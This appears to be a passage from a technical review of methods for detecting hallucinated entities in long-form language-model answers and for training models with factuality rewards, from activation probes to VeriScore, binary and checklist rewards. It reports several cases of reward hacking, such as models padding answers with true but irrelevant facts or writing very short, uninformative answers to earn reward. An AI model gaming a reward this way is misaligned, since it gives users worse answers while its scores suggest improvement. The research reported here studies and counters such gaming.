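A set of 157 biographies from one model is too narrow to train a general detector, so Obeso and colleagues automated the labelling to cover more subjects and models.

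LongFact++ combines the 2,280 prompts in LongFact with about ten times as many new ones. Most of the new prompts come from 1,000 narrow topics in fields such as law, medicine and history, with 20 questions on each. The rest request biographies, research overviews with references, or the background to landmark US court cases, which were chosen because less famous cases led to too many refusals. Each question ends with a suffix from the LongFact study that asks for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates.

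The model under study answers each prompt once. Claude Sonnet 4 then reads the question and answer, picks out the entities, searches the web for evidence on each, and labels each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Under its instructions, an entity must be correct in its sentence as well as real. "Opened in 1958" would fail, although 1958 is a real year and appears in the entry. Claude is also told to overlook technicalities and to choose "Insufficient Information" rather than guess.

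A program then discards any entity that it can't match to the answer's text. This step is needed because Claude occasionally hallucinates too. In one case, it marked a $5 million investment in Facebook as wrong, though the answer never mentioned one.

Obeso and colleagues count entities labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, much as Cao and colleagues did. A mention of Varga's evening classes would therefore count as hallucinated unless the college had put its staff register online. The labels also contain mistakes. A person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

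### Detecting errors during writing

Obeso and colleagues used these labels to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it produces each token). The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and converts it into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. For a stronger kind, they also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights. These adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty on such changes during training kept them very small.

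The labels apply to entities but the probe scores tokens, so each entity gets the highest score of any token in it. If the model writes "1958" as "195" and "8", and the probe gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the entity scores 0.8. An average would give 0.5 and weaken the signal, which is often in the last digits of a date. However, using the maximum can inflate the scores of long entities, because they have more chances to include a token with a stray high score.

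Suppose the probe also gives "technical drawing" 0.3 and "eleven years" 0.7, both labelled as hallucinated, and gives the supported entities "Szeged" and "Lenta Bridge" 0.1 and 0.4. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated entity with a supported one. The hallucinated entity has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The main comparison was with semantic entropy, an uncertainty method designed for short answers. To adapt it, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before an entity, had the model continue ten times, and grouped continuations with the same meaning. Continuations that scatter over many meanings indicate uncertainty. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

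| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical questions, none used in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (none used in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The gap between the probes and semantic entropy on long answers probably overstates the probes' advantage. "She also taught" has many true continuations, so sampled continuations can differ in meaning without any of them being false. Claude labelled both the probes' training data and the LongFact and HealthBench test answers, so a probe that had picked up Claude's labelling habits would do well on those tests. The gaps are smaller on TriviaQA and MATH, which have known correct answers. On MATH, with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy matched the linear probe at 0.85. But semantic entropy was designed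 for short answers, which may also explain why it did better on TriviaQA and MATH.

An AUC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. At a threshold where the LoRA probe flags 10% of supported LongFact entities, it catches 72% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 50 entities, ten of them hallucinated, it would flag about seven hallucinated entities and four supported ones. If only five of the 50 were hallucinated, more than half of the flags would be wrong.

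Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and abstain whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. On a test of short factual questions, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%. But it attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%, so the number of correct answers fell by more than half.

Later studies have reused and extended this work. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains new probes on the same annotations, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to supply a training reward. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses one model's activations to find errors in another's text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its detector token by token, without grouping tokens into entities, so a hallucinated phrase of ten tokens counts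 ten times as much as a single wrong token.

### Two rates, and what the prompts do to them

If a set of answers contains E entities, U of them unsupported, there are two natural rates:

unsupported entities per answer = U / number of answers

unsupported entities per entity = U / E

An annotator might mark five entities in the Varga biography, excluding her name: Szeged, the Lenta Bridge, 1958, technical drawing and eleven years. Under the rule of Obeso and colleagues, the last three count as hallucinated, so the rate per entity is 60%. If "Insufficient Information" did not count as hallucinated, only 1958 would, and the rate would be 20%.

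The two rates can also move separately when the answer changes:

| Version | Entities | Unsupported per answer | Unsupported per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Without the evening classes | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Original plus five correct names | 10 | 3 | 30% |

As with claims, a model can improve its entity scores by shortening or padding its answers without correcting any errors. A study should therefore report both rates and the number of entities.

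Both rates will usually be higher on prompts like these than in ordinary use. The suffix pushes a model toward details it may not know, whereas a casual question about who Varga was might only get the answer that she was a bridge engineer, which is true and leaves little room for error. Obeso and colleagues wanted errors for a detector to learn from, and they describe the answers as "hallucination-rich". They also removed explicit refusals to the biography questions. LongFact++ is useful for comparing two models on the same questions, but its rates don't show how often a model misleads its users.

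### What an entity count misses

Suppose the biography also says that Varga taught the architect Pál Keresz, when in fact Keresz taught her. Both people are real and only the relation between them is false, so a simple name match would accept the sentence. Nan and colleagues had already set aside errors of this kind because they are much harder to identify. Claude's instructions require each entity to be correct in context, so Claude might mark "Keresz", both names, or neither, and count the same mistake as one error, two, or none.

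Claude sometimes marks a longer phrase instead of a single entity, such as the claim that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. Marking longer phrases catches errors that a list of names would miss, but it also gives a whole clause the same weight as a single date. Most marked spans are short, with a median of five tokens.

An error may also contain no entity. "The bridge collapsed soon after it opened" has no name, date or number. If that sentence were false, it would be a worse error than a wrong year, but an annotator who marked only entities would not count it.

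*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks pairs of entities that a sentence explicitly connects, which it calls "elements". From a sentence stating that James Cook's ship Endeavour ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef on June 11, 1770, a model extracts the pairs Endeavour–Great Barrier Reef and Endeavour–June 11, 1770. The pairs from each sentence form a network in which each pair is a link. If the network is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model judges the whole sentence against ten search results. Otherwise, it judges the links one at a time, with the full sentence still in the prompt because a pair alone doesn't record how its entities are related, such as who taught whom.

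A sentence is refuted if any of its links is refuted. If no link is refuted but some remain unsettled, the model rewrites those parts as new claims, then searches and judges again. The false sentence about the bridge's collapse would probably go straight to the whole-sentence check, which doesn't depend on a name or a date.

Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences, using GPT-4o-mini for both. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label so that the most common label doesn't dominate. The two methods performed about equally well at separating supported sentences from all others, with 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore. ElementCheck was better when the methods also had to distinguish refuted sentences from unsettled ones, at 57.1% against 51.8%. Obeso and colleagues lose this distinction when they merge their two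 negative labels. The distinction remains difficult to make, as ElementCheck correctly labelled only about a quarter of the refuted sentences.

The second search seems to matter more than the shape of the network. In a version that didn't sort sentences by the network, searching again raised balanced accuracy on the two-label task from 55% to 70%. In a separate test, choosing at random which sentences to check link by link lowered balanced accuracy by only about one point. False links do more harm than missing ones. Removing half of the extracted pairs barely changed the result, but adding a few spurious pairs lowered it from 71% to 61%.

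ElementCheck also needs fewer model calls than the older claim-based methods, about 26 per answer compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE. But its final labels apply to whole sentences, so it can't supply the token labels that a detector needs to flag an error as the model writes.

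## The case for rewarding verified claims

Researchers built claim-level graders to compare finished models, but they can also use the graders' scores to train a model to avoid errors. Supporters argue that a language model usually holds more accurate information than its answers show, and that ordinary training does little to reward separating that information from guesses.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but it predicts training text poorly when the answer is worded differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, predicts the text better. A factuality reward gives any wording of "Paris" a high score and any other city a low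 one.

### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian and colleagues called their method FactTune. They had Llama-1-7B, a small open model, write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They scored every answer with a version of FActScore in which GPT-3.5 split the answer into claims and a small Llama model checked them against Wikipedia. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores became a preference pair, so ten biographies of one person could give up to 45 pairs. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), without any hand labeling.

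They tested the trained models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. These are the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2-7B:

| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct / incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Imitation of sample answers only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
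| FactTune, FActScore as reward | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, model confidence as reward | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Compared with the chat version, FactTune cut the share of incorrect claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers. The comparison with the imitation-only model is more informative because FactTune made fewer incorrect claims and more correct ones, which a model could not do just by writing less.

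The last row comes from a version that does not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This version worked less well, but the result supports the view that a model's consistency can help identify which of its claims are unreliable.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both the reward and the test score, so they also paid people to count errors using the relevant Wikipedia articles. For the Llama-1 version, the human ratings of accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers. This is strong evidence that the model had not merely learned to score well on FActScore, although the human raters relied on Wikipedia too. The style also changed. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers less conversational than the imitation-only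 model's in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies gave their facts out of chronological order.

### How ordinary training adds errors

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two stages. They first train it to imitate good answers, often written by people, and then train it to prefer answers that a judge finds helpful. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured what this does to biographies by Llama-2-70B:

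| Stage | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After imitating human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After preference training for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| FLAME, which changes both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

The two ordinary stages added about nine correct claims per biography and more than 21 incorrect ones. This is partly because the helpfulness judge tends to give long, detailed answers higher scores. The harm from imitating human answers is more surprising, because those answers were high quality.

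A smaller experiment with Llama-2-7B suggests an explanation. When the pretrained model could read retrieved Wikipedia passages, the FActScore of its biographies rose from 39.1 to 55.4. Lin and colleagues then trained it to write similar biographies without the passages. It scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 when trained on biographies it had written without retrieval. DPO with the retrieval-aided biographies marked as better lowered the score to 23.5. DPO on the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6.

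Their explanation is that the retrieval-aided biographies contained facts the model had never learned, so imitating them taught it to state things it had no basis for. Because of this result, most later methods let the model write its own answers and reward the more accurate ones, rather than giving it better answers to copy.

FLAME applies the principle only where a request needs facts. The model sorts the requests, so a request for a story about a pig on the moon keeps its human-written answer, while a question about the history of coffee gets answers from the pretrained model. For the preference stage, Lin and colleagues combined 18,603 helpfulness pairs with 4,211 factuality pairs. To make each factuality pair, they took the answers with the highest and lowest precision out of four, and they left out pairs whose helpfulness scores were far apart.

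The finished model still scored below the pretrained one, but made about ten more correct claims per biography. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge chose its answers over those of the ordinary pipeline in 51.2% of comparisons, so the gain in accuracy didn't make it less helpful. The mixture of pairs seems to matter, because when Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary imitation-trained model on only factuality pairs in the second stage, FActScore reached 47.1 but the win rate fell to 40.8%.

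The reward came from two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, one splitting answers into claims and the other checking them against Wikipedia. This grader was weak, and its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a human ranking (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test scores came from the standard FActScore software, which also checks claims with a Llama model and Wikipedia. A reward that is noisy on single answers can still make a model more accurate over thousands of pairs, provided that its mistakes aren't systematic. That assumption is harder to check when the test grader resembles the training grader, because both may make the same mistakes.

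*FactAlign* uses finer labels. It marks a whole answer as good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence as good only if every claim in it is supported. It then trains the model on both labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimization for three rounds, with new answers in each. The F1@100 of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 61.7 to 86.5. However, precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6% while the number of claims doubled from 67 to 135, so each answer contained roughly 28 unsupported claims instead of 15. The result for Llama-3-8B is better evidence of improved accuracy, because precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5% while the number of claims rose by only 9%.

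In a separate experiment, the developers trained Gemma-2B on 19 of LongFact's topics and tested it on the other 19. F1@100 on the unseen topics rose from 61.4 to 72.2, but training on general preference data alone raised it to 68.2. GPT-3.5 produced the training labels using Wikipedia. The tests used a SAFE-style check, also with Wikipedia, and FActScore with GPT-3.5.

After one round, *FactAlign* reached an F1@100 of only 77.1 on the full set of topics, and more passes over the same data made it worse. This result is the main argument for grading fresh answers at every step.

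### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Grading fresh answers requires a fast grader. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a team led by Meta rebuilt VeriScore to process sentences, searches and verdicts in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The team was concerned about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On six factual test sets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long reasoning. The team suspected that training on maths and code had put too little emphasis on facts, and tried to train a model to reason about facts as well.

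With S supported claims out of T, their reward is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The earlier example of an original answer, a cut version and a version padded with irrelevant facts shows what each term is for:

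| Answer | Supported / total | S / (T + 1) | log(1 + S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 / 20 | .57 | 2.56 |
| Cut | 5 / 5 | .83 | 1.79 |
| Padded | 20 / 28 | .69 | 3.04 |

The first term is nearly the same as precision, and it favors the cut answer. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero and lowers the scores of very short answers, so a single true claim scores .50 instead of 1. The second term favors detail, but with diminishing returns. The sixth supported claim adds .15 to the logarithm, and the twenty-first adds .05.

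Both terms score the padded answer above the original. Only J can penalize the padding, because only the judge checks whether the facts answer the question. The team had seen this problem in an early experiment, when the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The main experiment used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the headline results don't use the detail term, and J has a fairly small effect on the reward. If the judge accepted only the original answer in the table, the three rewards would be .67, .83 and .69, and the cut answer would still score highest. J can change the order only when the first terms differ by less than 0.1, which is probably common among several answers from one model.

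The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 7,000 prompts that Llama 4 had written to resemble real factual questions. For 3,000 of these prompts, the model wrote ten answers each, and the team trained it to imitate the most precise one. They then trained it on the remaining prompts with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compared four new answers to each prompt.

They tested it on LongFact, biographies and four other datasets. FAVA contains information-seeking questions from several sources, and AlpacaFact contains factual requests from real users. FactBench-Hard draws on difficult chatbot conversations, and Factory-Hard contains difficult prompts checked by people. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

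| Test set | Precision before → after | Supported claims before → after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
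| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

On average, precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. These results are the main evidence for factuality rewards because the model became both more precise and more detailed. The gain in detail was uneven, with about 40% of it coming from Factory-Hard, the only set where the judge preferred the starting model more often.

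The team also trained models with other combinations of the three terms:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
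| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone lowered the win rate to 43.5%. Adding the detail term produced the best precision in the table and more supported claims, but the worst win rate. The team found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term fixed this, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone. Supporters can reasonably conclude that this kind of reward hacking can be fixed, but the same table shows that a factuality score can rise while the answers get worse.

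The relevance term also helps explain why the GRPO model did better than the team's DPO model, which reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but had a win rate of only 37.8%. The team chose the DPO pairs by precision, without the relevance judge, so the fairest comparison is with the GRPO model trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Most of the advantage in quality therefore seems to come from the relevance term rather than from grading fresh answers.

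During training, Llama-3.3-70B ran VeriScore's steps and Llama-3.1-8B acted as the judge. For the test scores, the team used the original VeriScore with its own specially trained models, and GPT-4o as the judge. A trick that worked only on the training models should therefore have failed in the tests, but one that exploited how VeriScore splits claims and searches Google might still have worked. People didn't check any of the answers, because of the cost.

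The reward has become a standard point of comparison. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, uses it as one of two reinforcement learning baselines. Other designs have tried to discourage padding within the factuality term itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed fee, ε, for every claim:

reward = S − εT

At ε = 0.5, the original, cut and padded answers would earn 2, 2.5 and 6, respectively. But an answer must also pass a relevance check, and the padded one would get −1 if it failed. Under this rule, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct exceeds ε. The trainer can therefore set the required confidence directly, whereas under F1@K it depends on how well the rest of the answer scores.

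*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that simply subtracting the hallucination rate from the reward for a medical task invites reward hacking. The model's developers merge similar claims, weight each by how closely it matches the answer's sentences, and adjust the factuality penalty according to how well the answer performs its medical task. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards answers for covering a list of information the question calls for.

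### One contradiction, no reward

All these rewards give partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to exploit partial credit. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The biography of Ilse Varga would get 0 because the encyclopedia entry contradicts the bridge's opening date. With the date corrected, it would get 1, even though the entry doesn't mention the evening classes.

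They give several reasons to expect less noise from the binary reward. The verifier reads the whole answer at once, so the score doesn't depend on how a splitter divides it into claims. Because the reward is binary, a change of style can't raise it slightly. Failed searches also do less harm. If the retrieved documents are irrelevant, VeriScore labels true claims as unsupported, and different answers may lose different amounts by chance. The binary reward instead gives every answer 1, so GRPO learns nothing from that group.

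The same property can waste data. If one biography in four is free of contradictions, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO converts these to about +1.7 for the clean answer and −0.6 for each of the others. If all four contain a contradiction, none affects the model, even if one has a single error and another has twenty. Long answers are rarely free of errors, so a perfect verifier might leave a weak model with very little to learn from. The actual verifier flags only what its documents contradict, which probably makes the reward easier to earn.

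Chen and colleagues took their training prompts from real chatbot conversations. To save time, they searched Google once for each prompt, before training, and stored up to ten web pages. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks each new answer against the eight stored passages that best match it. This method handles two to four times as many answers in the same time as a VeriScore reward.

They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and compared several rewards. The hallucination rate below is the share of incorrect claims, averaged over biographies and WildHallucination, a second long-form test. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to rate answers to general requests. The last column is the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

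| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO with VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality as reward | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward cut the hallucination rate by 39%, slightly more than VeriScore did, and left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged. The difference between the two rewards was larger for Qwen3-4B, whose hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with the binary reward and to 46.9% with VeriScore. On two sets of short questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of incorrect answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because it learned to answer "I don't know". When told to guess, it still answered about as many questions correctly as before training.

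In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false ones. Chen and colleagues see this as the reward working as intended, since the user loses almost no correct information.

The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it looks, because the VeriScore reward it used seems to have been only the share of supported claims, without the relevance term that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found necessary. The drop on AlpacaEval fits that paper's result for a precision-only reward. A binary reward might still be better than the complete formula, but this experiment doesn't test that.

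Other ablations support the design more directly. Turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered the quality of general answers, as did asking the same verifier for a factuality rating from 0 to 10. Both a whole-answer check and an all-or-nothing score therefore seem necessary. The reward also needs a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weak penalty, the model collected rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty stopped this.

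The stable skill scores deserve some caution because Chen and colleagues halted training if any of them fell by more than 10%. The reward came from Qwen3-32B, while the factuality tests used GPT-4.1 to extract claims and GPT-4.1-mini to check them. The tests also checked claims separately, which the reward never did. These differences make it hard to attribute the improvement to quirks of Qwen3-32B.

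### Rewarding what the model already knows

FLAME's experiments suggest that a model should learn to state what it already knows, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* bases a reward on this idea. The method, KLCF, comes from researchers at Baidu and does all its searching before reinforcement learning begins.

Before training, the model answers each question eight times. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the claims in these answers against Wikipedia and labels each supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist of about ten facts that the model can produce. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The version for the 14-billion-parameter model was right about 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers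 of true and false claims.

During training, a verifier compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer agrees with C items, contradicts X and omits M, then

checklist recall = C / (C + X + M)

checklist precision = C / (C + X)

The truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer, whether or not it is on the checklist. In the main experiment, recall and precision each had a weight of ¼, and the average truthfulness score ½. Smaller terms covered format, length and general quality.

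Suppose the checklist for Varga has four items: she grew up in Szeged, she studied in Budapest, she designed the Lenta Bridge, and the bridge opened in 1964. Her biography agrees with two items, contradicts the date and omits Budapest, so its recall is .50 and its precision is .67. If its claims average .60 for truthfulness, the factual part of the reward is .59. Even with no change in the truthfulness score, the model would raise this to .68 by leaving out the wrong date and to .74 by correcting it.

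The researchers tested KLCF on FActScore's biographies, LongFact, Factory-Hard and LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the first two, with recall measured against a target of 64 supported claims:

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 46.8% | 68.5% | .61 | – |
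| FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | .63 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | .73 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 79.3% | .63 | 36.8% |
| KLCF (both) | 61.2% | 70.4% | .78 | 94.6% |

The checklist alone made answers fuller but slightly less precise on LongFact. The truthfulness model alone gave the highest precision, but the judge preferred the untrained model's answers. Together they improved precision and recall, though mostly recall on LongFact. KLCF also raised precision from 43.5% to 55.2% on LongWiki and from 30.2% to 35.0% on Factory-Hard.

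The win rates of about 95% are less impressive than they appear, because the opponent was a pretrained model with no assistant training and the judge, GPT-4.1, had instructions to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors fuller answers. The assistant version of the same model is a more realistic starting point. KLCF raised its FActScore from 61.1% to 65.0%, its LongFact precision from 78.8% to 80.8%, and its LongFact recall from .41 to .69. Similar gains at 7 and 32 billion parameters, starting from the pretrained models, suggest that the method doesn't depend on one model size.

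KLCF's practical advantage is speed. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Preparation took about 20 hours, but the checklists can be reused for many training runs. However, KLCF can't teach the model new facts, and it may reinforce errors that the Wikipedia check misses. The first limit is deliberate, since the researchers want the model to state honestly what it has already learned.

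The four test sets all concern factual writing, so they don't measure whether KLCF affects maths or coding. Their scores are also not fully independent of the reward. Qwen2.5-72B labelled the claims used to train the smaller reward models, and it also scored factuality in the tests. For FActScore, it used the same edition of Wikipedia for both tasks, so a false claim that it accepted could raise both the reward during training and the final score.

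## The case for rewards read from the model's own activations

KLCF avoids web searches during training by having a second language model estimate whether each claim is true. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Aaditya Prasad, Connor Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, instead get these estimates from probes trained on the model's own activations. They use the probes' scores as rewards and report a 58% reduction in hallucinations with Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model.

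Obeso and colleagues had already shown that activations contain information about a model's errors. A model with this information still makes the errors, which is puzzling. The Goodfire researchers suggest in their blog post on *Features as Rewards* that the model may not reliably distinguish requests for facts from requests for invention, or that ordinary training may have rewarded confident errors. The part of the network that checks a fact may also be poorly connected to the part that writes it. The method doesn't depend on which of these conjectures is right.

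### Rewarding repairs

Most factuality rewards score an answer. This one scores the model's attempts to repair errors in an answer it has already written.

The probes need labelled examples, and the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with access to web search. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma answer about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts four times each. Gemini picked out the entities, which here include longer checkable statements, and labelled each one twice. If the two labels disagreed, the entity went into the "Insufficient Information" group. Of almost five million entities, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and 12% had insufficient information. The study counts only the unsupported 23% as hallucinations, a narrower criterion than Obeso and colleagues used.

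Gemma then tried to repair the 1.14 million unsupported entities. The prompt presented each one as an entity that a grader had flagged in a student's answer, and Gemma could maintain, correct or retract it. Gemma corrected 48%, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. It retracted far fewer entities than it corrected, even though Gemini judged 69% of the retractions successful and only 15% of the corrections.

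With these labels, the researchers trained four probes on the activations of the original Gemma. Each step of reinforcement learning then works as follows:

1. The model in training writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers. A localization probe uses the copy's activations to mark where each entity begins and ends.
3. A classification probe estimates the probability that each entity is hallucinated, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
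4. The model in training writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged entity, in a separate context.
5. The frozen copy reads the repairs. One probe scores the corrections and another scores the retractions.
6. Training compares each repair's reward with the average for its group of 32, much as GRPO does with whole answers.

In the biography of Ilse Varga, the classification probe might flag "1958". One possible repair is to state that the bridge actually opened in 1964, and another is to state that the model is uncertain of the date and the reader should check it.

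The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of the chance that it fixed the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The reward for a retraction is

0.65 × (probe score − λ)

with the part in brackets kept between the same limits. Retractions are easier to learn, so λ rises when they make up more than 40% of the repairs and falls when they make up less. The frozen Gemma also acts as a judge of the wording. Garbled repairs get −0.2, and repairs that are too vague or leave the claim standing get 0. A correction that passes the basic check but is less specific than the original claim can earn at most 0.65.

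Suppose λ is 0.1 and the retraction of "1958" scores 0.9, which gives it a reward of 0.52. A correction's reward equals its score, so a correction to 1964 that scores 0.8 earns 0.8, and one to 1961 that scores 0.1 earns 0.1. The model therefore gains by attempting a correction only if it expects a score above 0.52. This encourages it to correct a claim when it knows the right answer and retract it otherwise.

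During training, the model began to correct more hallucinations instead of retracting them. After 60 steps, it successfully repaired 53% of the hallucinations that the probes had found, almost always by retracting them. After 360 steps, it repaired 52%, but just under a third of those repairs were corrections. The 300 steps in between therefore made the repairs more informative but no more likely to succeed.

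### Cost and calibration

The first argument for probes is that they cost less. Gemini could have scored the repairs directly during training, but at $35 per thousand searches, scoring 32,768 repairs in each of 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064. Scoring with the probes took 12.43 hours on 128 rented processors, which Prasad and colleagues price at $3,818, about one-ninetieth as much.

The lower figure leaves out the cost of the labels. If each request to Gemini used one search, checking five million entities twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 repairs would have cost about $58,000 at the same price. That would reduce the advantage to five- to sixfold for a first training run, although later runs can reuse the probes. Gemini is also an expensive alternative, so a comparison with the faster verifiers that other researchers use for rewards would probably narrow the gap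 further.

The second argument is that the probes are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases they score at 0.7 are positive. Calibration matters because the reward weighs an uncertain correction against a safer retraction. If a score of 0.8 meant a success rate of only 40%, the model would learn to make corrections when it should retract.

Asking Gemma to rate its own repairs works less well than using the probes. In one test, the original Gemma wrote 256 repairs for each detected error. A single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. Choosing among the 256 by Gemma's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, raised this to 22%, and choosing with the probes raised it to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more, but the researchers lacked the resources to repeat that experiment with the final method.

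This is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings don't reflect. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that information, because the probes were also trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma gave its ratings without that training.

### Where the 58% comes from

In the test, the localization and classification probes monitor each answer. When they flag an entity, the model adds a repair after the error and continues from there. For the main result, the model writes 32 candidate repairs for each flagged entity, and the probes select the best one among those that take the most common action. Gemini then labels the hallucinations in the finished answer and grades the repairs.

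The number of errors left in an average answer is

errors remaining = hallucinations in the text + true statements altered − hallucinations repaired

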